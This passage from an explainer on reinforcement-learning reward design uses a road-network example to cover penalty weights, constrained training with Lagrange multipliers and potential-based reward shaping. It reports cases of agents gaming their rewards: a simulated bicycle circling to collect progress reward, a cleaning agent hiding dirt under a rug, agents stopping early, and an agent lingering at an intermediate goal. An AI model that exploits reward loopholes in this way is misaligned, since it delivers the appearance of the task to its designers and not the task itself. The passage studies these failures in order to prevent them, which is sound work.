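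Liu and colleagues observed agents ending episodes early in their largest building, which has three targets. They had cut the time penalty to a tenth there, because agents need longer to explore before they see or hear anything useful. One team's return was much higher than that of the other methods, but its success rate did not improve as much, because its agents sometimes stopped after finding only the easier targets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the part of the reward that tracks distance to the targets, since agents that stop avoid large penalties from it. The episode ends when both agents stop, and each stop incurs a penalty of only 0.2. Lowering the time penalty could not remove this incentive, because it came from the distance term.

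## Setting the size of a penalty, or using a limit instead

If each minute of travel is penalized, the size of the penalty determines how many minutes the planner will add to a trip to avoid a jam. The designer can choose the size by working out at which penalties the best route changes, or by converting every outcome into money. The designer can also set a limit, such as an average trip of at most 30 minutes, and let training find the penalty that meets it.

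### Where the best route changes

Suppose the planner gets 100 for arriving, loses 10 for each congested stretch and c for each minute of driving, and pays nothing for distance. The routes then score:

- Direct: 80 − 20c
- Ring: 90 − 28c
- Detour: 100 − 75c

When c is zero, the Detour scores highest. Raising c lowers its score fastest because it takes the longest, and the Ring ties with it when 100 − 75c = 90 − 28c, so c = 10/47, or about 0.213. The Direct route ties with the Ring when 90 − 28c = 80 − 20c, so c = 10/8, or 1.25. The Direct route's score reaches zero at c = 80/20 = 4. If staying put scores 0, it is the car's best choice whenever c is above 4.

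| Charge per minute | Best choice | Minutes that avoiding one congested stretch is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.213 | Detour | More than 47 |
| 0.213 to 1.25 | Ring | 8 to 47 |
| 1.25 to 4 | Direct | 2.5 to 8 |
| Above 4 | Stay put | Less than 2.5 |

The right-hand column gives the exchange rate, 10/c. The Detour takes 47 minutes longer than the Ring and avoids one more congested stretch, so it is worth taking only if avoiding that stretch is worth more than 47 minutes. Doubling the congestion charge to 20 would double the first two thresholds but leave their exchange rates at 47 and 8 minutes.

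The designer doesn't need to know the value of a minute precisely. Any charge in a nearly sixfold range makes the planner take the Ring, and with the network's distance charge of 0.2 per kilometre the range is wider, from 0.064 to 0.875 per minute. But when the charge is close to a threshold, a small change in travel times can change the route. At 0.22 per minute the planner takes the Ring, but if roadworks ended and the Detour became three minutes faster, the planner would switch to it.

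Staying put can be right for someone at home who can skip the trip, but not for a passenger already in the car. The earlier remedy for deliberate crashes, charging every failed trip for the full time limit, also penalizes staying put. With a limit of 180 minutes, a car that never leaves loses 180c, while the Direct route scores 80 − 20c. The Direct route is ahead by 80 + 160c, which is positive at any charge, so the last row of the table disappears and the Direct route is best at every charge above 1.25.

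### The price of a kilometre in routing software

The route-planning software GraphHopper has a setting, distance_influence, for the number of seconds a detour must save per extra kilometre. In the documentation's example, a reference route is 10 kilometres long and takes 600 seconds. With distance_influence at 100, the software chooses an 11-kilometre alternative only if it takes no more than 500 seconds.

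Older documentation from GraphHopper gives the formula. Each stretch of road has a weight, and the software looks for the route with the lowest total:

weight = distance / (speed × priority) + distance × distance_influence

The first term is the travel time, and a priority below 1 increases it. With a priority of 0.1, the software counts each minute on a road as ten when it compares routes, but the travel time it reports doesn't change. If distance_influence is zero and every priority is 1, the comparison omits distance, and the software returns the fastest route however long it is. The same documentation gives 70 as the default for distance_influence.

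In the road network, each kilometre deducts 0.2 points and each minute deducts 0.5. A kilometre therefore counts as much as 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds, so the matching setting is 24. The default of 70 would select a different route for some trips. With no jams, for example, the 90-kilometre motorway route takes 45 minutes. It is 30 kilometres longer than the Detour but 1,800 seconds faster, so it saves 60 seconds per extra kilometre. At 24 the software chooses the motorway, which has the higher true return (59.5 against 50.5), and at 70 it chooses the Detour.

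Because the setting has a unit, people can tell when a value makes no sense. In a forum thread, *Either custom model or weighting not working as expected*, a user who had been advised to try 200 asked whether it was "just some magic number", and the reply explained the unit. In another thread, *Alternative_route.max_weight_factor < 1?*, a user proposed one billion to put distance ahead of time, which would require each extra kilometre to save about 32 years. The reply was that more than a few hundred is unlikely to make sense.

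Other planners give different weights to different kinds of travel time. According to OpenTripPlanner's *Route Request*, the bikeReluctance setting multiplies cycling time to reflect how bad it is compared with the same time on public transport. Its default is 2, so ten minutes on a bicycle count as much as twenty on a bus.

### Pricing outcomes in money

Designers often set weights by trial and error, partly, Knox and colleagues suspect, because they lack a principled way to compare outcomes measured in different units. Knox and colleagues propose measuring every outcome in money. A trip's score would be the change it causes in the expected net profit of everyone affected, and outcomes without a market price would be valued at what people are willing to pay for them.

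Governments already publish some of these prices for planning roads and railways. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, compares its own values of travel time with the federal ones. An hour of travel by an average road vehicle is worth $22.85 in California's model and $29.15 in the federal guidance. If one point in the road network is worth one dollar, these values come to 0.38 and 0.49 points per minute, and the planner selects the Ring with either penalty. The federal guidance also doubles the value of time spent waiting for public transport. A designer who penalizes every minute equally would miss this difference.

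Agencies price the risk of death using the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation (2013) defines this as what people would pay for small reductions in risk that together lower the expected number of deaths by one. The department puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

The road network so far assumes that crashes are equally likely on all routes. Suppose instead that every kilometre carries a chance of one in 100 million that someone dies. At $14.2 million per death, this adds 14 cents to the 20 cents that a kilometre already costs in fuel and wear. The Ring then scores 67.5 and the Direct route 66.6, so the Ring's lead shrinks from 3 points to less than 1. (The same prices, used in reverse, show how much crash risk a reward function would accept for a faster trip.)

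The Ring's lead is so small that an error in the price could reverse it. When the US Department of Transportation (2008) set the value at $5.8 million, it also required its analysts to repeat their calculations at $3.2 million and $8.4 million, because any such figure is imprecise. The same proportions applied to today's value would give a range of about $7.8 million to $20.6 million. At the top of that range, a kilometre costs almost 41 cents and the Direct route overtakes the Ring.

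Expressing penalties in money also makes some weights easy to update. Knox and colleagues point out that fuel prices change often, and that some learning methods can find a good policy for new weights without further training on the task.

### Whose values count

Prices based on willingness to pay depend on how much money people have. In its guidance, the US Department of Transportation values travel time at a percentage of hourly income that varies with the trip's purpose, distance and kind of transport. If a point is worth a dollar and there is no charge for distance, the thresholds of 0.213 and 1.25 points per minute are $12.77 and $75 an hour. A planner that used each passenger's own income would send someone whose time it valued at $12 an hour on the 75-minute Detour, and someone whose time it valued at $80 an hour straight through the centre. Using one average value for everybody avoids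 this, but the planner then doesn't reflect what each passenger would pay.

If residents of a poor district can pay less for quiet than residents of a rich one, a planner that prices noise by willingness to pay will send more traffic past the poor district. Adding up everyone's gains and losses does not correct this, because a large gain to drivers can outweigh a loss to residents whom nobody compensates. Prices inferred from people's behaviour have the same weakness, since behaviour also depends on income.

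Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function matches the interests of the people it affects. Money gives outcomes a common unit, but someone still has to decide whose willingness to pay counts and whether to adjust it for wealth.

### Setting a limit on the average

Finding one weight for three known routes takes a few lines of algebra, but finding several for a trained agent can take hundreds of training runs. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) describes a video game agent that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time. The researchers tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement, and only two of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did well at the task. When they added a third requirement, not running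 out of energy, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met all three and did well at the task.

They propose that designers state the limits directly. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more costs to the usual states, actions and rewards. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as finding the policy π that solves

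maximise R(π), subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i

where R(π) is the expected return, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of the i-th cost over an episode, and dᵢ is the limit on it.

Suppose a taxi company wants as little congestion as possible and promises that its trips will take at most 30 minutes on average. The reward is 100 for arriving minus 10 for each congested stretch, the cost is the number of minutes, and d is 30. The usual method turns the limit back into a penalty, with a weight λ called the Lagrange multiplier:

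L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − 30)

For any fixed multiplier λ, the same policy maximises both L and the earlier reward with a penalty of λ per minute, because the extra 30λ is the same for every route. When λ is below 0.213, the planner always takes the Detour and averages 75 minutes, which breaks the limit. When λ is just above 0.213, it always takes the Ring and averages 28 minutes, two minutes under the limit.

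At a penalty of exactly 10/47, the two routes tie, and the planner can mix them. If it takes the Detour on a share p of trips, the average time is 28 + 47p, which reaches the limit of 30 when p = 2/47, or about 4%. This policy averages 90.43 points, compared with 90 for the Ring, and no policy within the limit does better. To follow it, the planner has to choose at random or keep count of past trips. Roy and colleagues note that ordinary Markov decision processes always have an optimal policy without randomness, but constrained ones may not.

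The limit covers only the average, so the company has kept its promise even though two passengers in every 47 spend 75 minutes in the car. Under the network's true reward, the average trip is worth 70.1 points, compared with 71 if every car took the Ring.

Other limits lead to other prices:

| Limit on the average time | Multiplier | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes or more | 0 | Always the Detour |
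| Between 28 and 75 minutes | 0.213 | A mixture of the Ring and the Detour |
| Between 20 and 28 minutes | 1.25 | A mixture of the Direct route and the Ring |
| Under 20 minutes | Grows without end | None meets the limit |

A limit of exactly 28 minutes makes the planner take the Ring every time. The designer can also use the table to check a limit. At a dollar per point, a 30-minute limit values an hour at $12.77, less than half the federal figure, and a 25-minute limit values it at $75. If the hourly value a limit implies seems wrong, the limit is probably wrong too.

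### How training adjusts the multiplier

The designer doesn't have to calculate the multiplier in advance. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ by a rule that OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives as

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it has room to spare. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes it as "a learned price of constraint violation".

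For the taxi company, suppose λ starts at 0, η = 0.001, and the planner always finds the best route for the current λ. The planner first takes the Detour, which exceeds the limit by 45 minutes, so λ rises by 0.045. After five such updates, λ is 0.225 and the planner switches to the Ring. The Ring is two minutes under the limit, so λ falls by 0.002 per update until it drops below 0.213 and the planner takes the Detour again. λ then moves between 0.211 and 0.257 in a cycle of 47 updates, two with the Detour and 45 with the Ring. The average time over the cycle is exactly the 30-minute limit. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 0.213.

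The planner never learns the optimal mixture as a single policy. Stopping training at an arbitrary moment would usually produce a planner that always takes the Ring, and occasionally one that always takes the Detour. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is a general problem. In its example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. With almost any weights, the best policy keeps the agent in one of the three regions as much as possible, which breaks a requirement. With equal weights, all policies score the same, so the reward doesn't distinguish the right one from the others.

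To solve this, they train a policy that takes the multipliers as part of its input, and they keep updating the multipliers after training ends. They prove that the resulting behaviour meets the limits in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. The taxi company's planner would in effect keep a running total of minutes saved, and send a car on the Detour whenever it had saved enough. With the usual training method, the policy takes time to adjust when the multiplier changes. In one of their runs, the agent changed its behaviour about 8,000 short trials after the multiplier crossed the critical value, and it fell further short of the requirement in the meantime.

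### A road that no weight selects

Suppose a fourth road opens that takes 60 minutes and has some slow traffic, which adds a congestion charge of 5. It scores 95 − 60c. It beats the Ring only if c is below 5/32, or 0.156, and beats the Detour only if c is above 5/15, or 0.333, so no value of c satisfies both conditions.

| Charge per minute | Ring | Fourth road | Detour | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
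| 0 | 90 | 95 | 100 | Detour |
| 0.1 | 87.2 | 89 | 92.5 | Detour |
| 0.213 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 84.0 | Ring or Detour |
| 0.3 | 81.6 | 77 | 77.5 | Ring |

A hard limit of 60 minutes on every trip does select the fourth road, because it rules out the Detour and the fourth has the least congestion of the roads that remain. This would suit a passenger who hates traffic and doesn't mind travelling for an hour to avoid it, but not people with the network's true reward, under which the fourth road scores at most 65 and the Ring 71.

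Limiting the average trip time to 60 minutes would not make the planner choose the fourth road. The planner could meet the limit by taking the Detour on 68% of trips and the Ring on the rest, which averages 96.8 points before any penalty for time, compared with 95 for the fourth road. By changing the share of trips on each route, it can reach any average time between those of the Ring and the Detour. Ruling out such mixtures would require a rule that applies to each trip.

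Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the same difficulty in deep learning generally. In their example, a program must minimise cos x while keeping sin x no higher than ε, with x between 0 and π/2. The solution is where sin x equals ε. But cos x + c sin x is smallest at x = π/2 when c is below 1 and at x = 0 when c is above 1, so no fixed weight c leads the program to the right answer.

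The problem is the shape of the penalty as well as its size. If the planner loses no points for the first 60 minutes and 1 point for each minute after that, the Detour scores 85 and the fourth road scores 95. A designer can therefore use a penalty to get the planner to choose the fourth road, but only by building the limit into the penalty.

### Limits on single trips

If travel times are known in advance, the planner can enforce a limit on every trip simply by discarding any route that takes too long. If travel times vary, the planner must also track the time used so far, for the same reason as in the grid with two exits. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated cost to the state and penalises every episode that goes over the limit. With an infinite penalty, only policies that never exceed the limit are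 acceptable.

On real roads, a crash can block any route, so there may be no policy that always avoids late trips. The designer can then limit how often trips run late. Roy and colleagues set such limits with a cost that is 1 when an unwanted event happens and 0 otherwise, so its average is how often the event happens. With a limit of 1% on trips of more than 60 minutes, the planner would take the fourth road 99 times in 100 and the Detour once.

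*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* shows that a hard limit on cost can bound the gap between the sensor score and the true score if the cost covers every loophole. The cleaning agent could raise its sensor score without cleaning by covering dirt with a rug, or by picking dirt up and never taking it to the bin. The cost counts both, so the sensor score always equals the true score plus the cost. Capping the cost at K in every episode therefore guarantees a true score of at least the sensor score minus K. The experiment instead used a fixed penalty of 2, which does not provide this guarantee. The agent trained with the penalty stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four pieces to the bin, compared with none for the agent without the penalty.

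### When to use a limit

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and limits for non-negotiable requirements. An electric car with a range of 50 kilometres cannot complete the Detour, however many jams that route avoids, so the planner should treat the car's range as a limit. Driving time in an ordinary taxi is usually a preference, because each extra minute matters a little and there is no point at which the trip suddenly becomes unacceptable.

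A limit is a poor way to express a preference. Under a 60-minute limit, the planner receives no penalty for minutes within the limit, but it must reject a 61-minute trip whatever its advantages. A designer can combine a penalty with a limit by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each minute and also forbidding trips of more than an hour.

Limits make it easier for other people to check the designer's decisions. Ramirez and colleagues argue that anyone can test whether a stated limit is met, and that relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. If a taxi company promised 30 minutes and then allowed 40, it would have to say so. Few customers would notice if it lowered the charge per minute from 0.25 to 0.2, even though that would switch every trip from the Ring to the Detour.

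They also argue that limits are easier to tune. In one test, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude brought it within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. Accuracy was 84% with the multiplier and 74% with the penalty weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, and that a model can meet a limit on its training data and still break it on new data.

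### How well constrained training works

Tuning appears to be harder in reinforcement learning. OmniSafe's documentation warns that a large starting value or step size for the multiplier can reduce reward, while small ones can let the agent break its limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that the usual update rules need retuning for each environment and that large multipliers can destabilise learning. Ramirez and colleagues trained their classifier on a small problem in about five seconds, whereas an agent has to estimate its costs from noisy episodes while its behaviour keeps changing.

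The multiplier also tends to overshoot, as it did for the taxi company. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced this to the update rule, which responds only to the accumulated excess. They added terms for the current excess and how fast it is changing, as engineers do in thermostats and cruise controls, and got better results on a standard set of safety tasks.

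Researchers were still working on this in 2026. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the cost passes the limit, even when the cost estimate is exact. Its method replaces the jump with a smooth rise. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to give each state its own multiplier, and adds a penalty that responds immediately to violations so that the policy swings less.

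Spoor and colleagues tested how well agents trained with the common methods stay within set limits. They used eight simulated tasks, four in which a robot moves around while avoiding hazards and four in which it runs under a speed restriction. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. They then compared the best fixed multiplier for a given limit with two rules that adjust the multiplier automatically, the basic update and a version of Stooke and colleagues' method. The study took 2,480 training runs.

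| Method | Average cost above the limit, out of 16 cases |
|---|---|
| Best fixed multiplier | 7 |
| Basic update rule | 4 |
| Version of Stooke and colleagues' rule | 7 |

Some of these violations were tiny, such as a cost of 25.35 against a limit of 25, but others were large. In one navigation task with a limit of 10, the tested version of Stooke and colleagues' rule had an average cost of 27.5. Its return was more than three times that of the basic rule, which kept to the limit. But Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of Stooke and colleagues' rule, without the term for how fast the cost is changing, so the comparison is weak evidence about the full method. No method was best throughout, and changing the limit could change the ranking within a task.

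Results also varied widely between runs of the same method, so an agent could break a limit that the method met on average. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. The taxi company could train with a 28-minute limit to keep a promise of 30 minutes, which would also remove the occasional trips on the Detour.

Fixed multipliers don't transfer well from one task to another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how large a fixed multiplier could be before the average return fell to 75% or less of its value without a multiplier. Among the values tested, the largest acceptable multiplier was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in two others.

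Combining limits creates a further difficulty. Roy and colleagues' agents could meet each of five limits separately while still reaching the goal, but with all five together, the agent met the limits and stopped trying to reach the goal. The researchers fixed this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and by letting that requirement's multiplier also raise the weight on the main reward. When they set an impossible limit, that an agent never touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed, and they had to cap the multipliers' combined size to keep training stable.

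## Speeding up learning without changing the best route

A reward function can be correct and still teach an untrained agent almost nothing. If each of the 12 junctions on the Direct route offers three roads, an agent that chooses at random will follow the whole route about once in 531,000 attempts (3¹²). It may reach the destination another way, but until it does, it gets no reward for arriving. Penalties for minutes and kilometres don't help at this stage, because they teach an agent that has never arrived only that driving loses points. Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need training time that grows exponentially with the size of the task before it finds the goal even once.

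Designers therefore add shaping rewards, usually for getting closer to the destination. Some of these change which route is best.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but "did not punish it for driving away from it", a passage which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Some later accounts, including *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, say it circled the goal.) Half of each circle brought the bicycle closer to the goal and earned reward, and the other half took it away without penalty. If the goal is far off, an agent riding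 a circle with a radius of 50 metres earns reward for about 100 metres of progress per lap.

The same fault is easy to reproduce on the road network. Suppose the planner earns 1 point for every kilometre by which it shortens the remaining road distance, and loses nothing when that distance grows. The car can repeatedly drive one kilometre towards the destination and one kilometre back, earning a point for each 2-kilometre round trip. If there is no time penalty, these trips lose points only when the distance penalty is above 0.5 per kilometre, and the network's true penalty is 0.2. A time limit doesn't fix the problem either, because the car earns the most by repeating the trip until it has just enough time left to arrive.

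Charging for time as well makes shuttling lose points overall at ordinary speeds. With the true charges of 0.5 per minute and 0.2 per kilometre, shuttling gains points only above 100 kilometres per hour. But if the designer doubles the bonus to 2 points per kilometre, it gains points at any speed above 37.5 kilometres per hour.

Even without shuttling, the one-sided bonus favours roads that start in the wrong direction. Suppose the Detour passes through a village 25 kilometres from the destination by the shortest road. The car goes from 10 kilometres away to 25 without penalty, then earns 25 points on the way in, whereas the Direct route earns 10.

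Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove that a one-sided bonus, which counts only rises in the measure of progress, gives a positive total on every loop along which that measure varies. Rises and falls cancel around a closed loop, so the rises, and therefore the bonus, add up to half of the total movement. The two also trained agents with such a bonus to cross a small grid, and none of the 20 runs learned the task. In their setting, stepping back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares yields a discounted bonus of about 2, roughly what an agent gets for reaching the goal.

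Whether the loop does any harm depends on the other reward terms. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars, with a one-sided bonus of 1 point per metre of progress. The arm moves so little per step that going back and forth adds less than 0.09 points, while the penalty for the two steps subtracts 0.1, so the loop always lowers the total reward. The bonus also helped only slightly, as the arm reached its goal without a collision in 94.3% of trials with it and 93.7% without it.

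### Potential-based shaping

The remedy is to deduct for retreating exactly what the agent earned by advancing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this idea its general form. The designer picks a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, typically higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

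F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the task. Their theorem states that every policy that was optimal without F is still optimal with it, and vice versa.

The proof takes one line for a trip through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Discounting each shaping reward and adding them up gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero wherever a trip ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence where it starts, so shaping adds the same amount to every trip it could take, and therefore to averages over trips. As Klassen points out, the shaped value of any policy is its original value minus the potential of the starting state, so near-optimal policies keep their rank too.

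For the road network, a natural potential is minus the remaining road distance in kilometres, which is −10 at the start and 0 at the destination. Without discounting, a car earns one point for each kilometre it gets closer to the destination and loses one for each kilometre it gets farther away, so shuttling back and forth earns nothing overall. A car on the Detour loses 15 points on the way out to the village and earns 25 on the way in, for a total of 10, the same as on the Direct route.

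With discounting, a car can receive points for standing still, but no more in total than it would for driving to its destination. If γ is 0.99 and the car stands still 10 kilometres away, it receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 points per step. If it idles forever, its discounted total is 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 points. A car that arrives also receives 10, plus its reward for arriving.

The potential needn't be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to derive potentials from a model's judgement of images. The original theorem covers only fixed potentials, but the paper notes that an extension of it holds even if the potential changes during training. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) reviews a large family of methods that adapt their shaping as the agent learns.

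### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes the best policy on some task, so it may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. Such a change can still be harmless on a particular task, as a bonus of the wrong form was for the robot arm.

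The reason is fairly intuitive without discounting. If a bonus adds up to zero around every loop, then all ways of reaching a junction from the start collect the same total. That total can serve as the junction's potential, so the bonus is potential-based. If the bonus doesn't add up to zero around some loop, the agent gains or loses points each time it goes round, and in some tasks this will decide what the agent does.

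### What happens at the end of a trip

The guarantee depends on the potential being zero at the end of every trip. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. One is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, entering the first exit earns 1,000 and entering the second earns 110, so the agent learns to take the wrong one. Setting both potentials to zero fixes this. Grześ applies the same rule to trips that a time limit cuts short, because the state where time runs out is also an end state.

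If the potential is minus the remaining distance and a crash ends the trip, the rule makes the potential jump to zero at the crash. A car that crashes 5 kilometres from its destination therefore collects 5 points at once, whereas driving the next kilometre earns only 1. Over the whole trip the car gains nothing by crashing, since the shaping rewards add up to 10 either way and it misses the 100 points for arriving, but an untrained agent has no experience of those 100 points.

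Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that this would cause more deaths early in training and tested the prediction on a grid with a strip of lava that ends the episode if the agent steps into it. With straight-line distance as the potential, a step into the lava halfway along the path earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Early in training, agents with this potential died in the lava more than twice as often. That hardly matters in a simulator, but a designer training a real vehicle would have to prevent the crashes some other way.

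### Shaping cannot supply a missing penalty

The theorem applies to any reward the designer starts with, so the best policy stays the same even when that reward is faulty. For the planner penalized only for congestion, adding the remaining-distance potential raises the return of the Direct route from 80 to 90, the Ring from 90 to 100, and the Detour from 100 to 110. The car still takes the Detour, which still leads the Ring by 10 points.

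A potential based on distance doesn't discourage long routes, although it looks as if it should, because it measures how far the car still has to go, not how far it has driven. If a designer sees long detours in testing and adds a potential-based progress reward, the agent will learn the same detours in less training. If the progress reward does shorten the routes of a fully trained agent, it probably isn't potential-based.

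Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Think before Go*, provide a good example. Their robot receives a photograph of a place in an unfamiliar building and has to find it. The basic reward pays for reducing the remaining distance, with a bonus for success and a deduction of 0.01 per step. The robot still wandered, so they added a penalty for distance travelled and for returning to places it had already visited. In the appendix, they write the whole thing as a potential:

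Φ = λ × (path length so far + revisit cost) + remaining distance + remaining viewing angle

Here a lower Φ is better, and the robot earns the amount by which Φ falls at each step. The formula has the form of a difference between potentials, so the sum over a trip telescopes as before. But path length starts at zero, grows to the full length of the trip and is never reset, so the sum still includes a deduction of λ for every metre travelled, which is an ordinary distance penalty.

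On the road network, with λ at 0.4 per kilometre and no revisit cost or viewing angle, the returns are as follows.

| Route | Arrival and traffic | Plus remaining distance as potential | Plus path length in the potential | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80 | 90 | 86 | 68 |
| Ring | 90 | 100 | 90 | 71 |
| Detour | 100 | 110 | 86 | 50.5 |

Penalizing path length changes the best route from the Detour to the Ring, which a true shaping reward cannot do. If the designer followed Grześ's rule and set the potential to zero on arrival, the last step of the Detour would add back all 24 points of its distance penalty, and the Detour would be the best route again.

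The revisit cost may behave differently. The main text describes a counter that only goes up, which would make it a real penalty too, but the formula in the appendix gives a fixed cost whenever the robot is in a place it has visited before. If the formula is taken literally, the robot would lose a little when it enters an area it has already visited and get it back when it leaves, so most of the penalty would cancel.

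Li and colleagues wanted to change the robot's behaviour, and the results suggest they did. They measured how often the robot succeeded and how efficient its paths were, using the shortest-path score described earlier.

| Added terms | Success rate | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| Path length only | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Revisits only | 91.6% | 70.6% |
| Both | 94.0% | 71.2% |

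Penalizing path length alone made the robot more efficient and slightly less successful, as one would expect. They also warn that introducing the penalties too early can make "doing nothing" attractive, because a robot that can't yet find its goal loses fewer points by staying put, so they trained with the basic reward first and added the penalties later. This is all reasonable, but a term that is meant to change the best policy should appear in the reward as a penalty, with a weight that people can check. Hao's reward includes a penalty for coming close to a pillar, which lengthens the arm's path by about 19%, and he explicitly calls it an augmentation because it changes the best policy on purpose.

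### Does safe shaping speed up learning?

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that it speeds up learning. Many agents learn by keeping a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that such an agent with potential-based shaping makes exactly the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial table has each state's potential, Φ, added to its entries. Under the usual ways of choosing actions, the two agents behave identically. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at each state's value, and a bad guess can slow learning. For agents with a table, Wiewiora recommends putting the guess in the initial table and leaving the reward alone.

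The best guess is the true value of each state under the optimal policy. Every correct move then earns zero on average and every mistake earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Designers usually don't know these values, since knowing them would make training unnecessary.

A rougher estimate of the distance to the goal can be much less useful, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments show. They did 160 training runs on small grids with a single gap in a wall or a strip of lava, using agents that could see only the squares around them. On the lava grid, agents learned faster than without shaping when the potential was based on the length of the shortest open path. Straight-line distance made no detectable difference. It leads the agent to the barrier instead of the gap, as it would lead a car to a river bank with no bridge. A route planner can avoid this problem because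 it has a map and can calculate road distance.

With the shortest-path potential, some agents with a narrower view got stuck in loops on the grid with a wall and never learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward for standing still that discounting produces. They added a constant to the potential to turn this reward into a small loss, but the loops remained, so the reward can't be the whole explanation. Adding such a constant doesn't change the best policy, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that it can affect how much experience an agent needs.

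For more complex machines, the gain in learning speed may be small. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, taught a simulated two-legged robot to run. They compared direct rewards, such as one for being upright, with potential-based rewards, such as one for becoming more upright. The robot learned only marginally faster with the potential-based rewards, but their size mattered much less, so they needed less tuning. Jeon, Heim and colleagues also left the discount factor out of the shaping formula because training was unstable with it, and acknowledged that this technically gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

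The case for potential-based shaping is therefore modest. It's worth trying when a designer has a good estimate of the remaining cost, and it removes one cause of wrong behaviour. Designers comparing agents should still score them on the reward without the shaping terms, as Jeon and colleagues did.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

One of Jeon and colleagues' two versions rewards the agent for being in a good position, and the other rewards it for getting into one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses a three-state example to show that a reward for being there can be far more dangerous. An agent in the common state earns 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M and then returns to the common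 state. People care about the average reward per step.

Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and averages 0.97 points per step, the best possible result. Now suppose the designer, to encourage the agent, gives it 5 points, a twentieth of M, for each step at the instrumental goal. Under this proxy, always moving on averages about 1.03 points per step and staying at the instrumental goal averages 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible.

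A much smaller mistake would have the same effect. With these numbers, staying becomes the best choice under the proxy once it gives more than 0.99 points at the instrumental goal, less than 1% of the final reward. The main theorem generalises this to proxies that mix the true reward with the value of each state, meaning the future reward the agent can expect from there. However small the share of value in the mixture, the agent ends up with the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

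The theorem covers only this three-state example. The paper suggests that the danger is greatest in tasks with two features:

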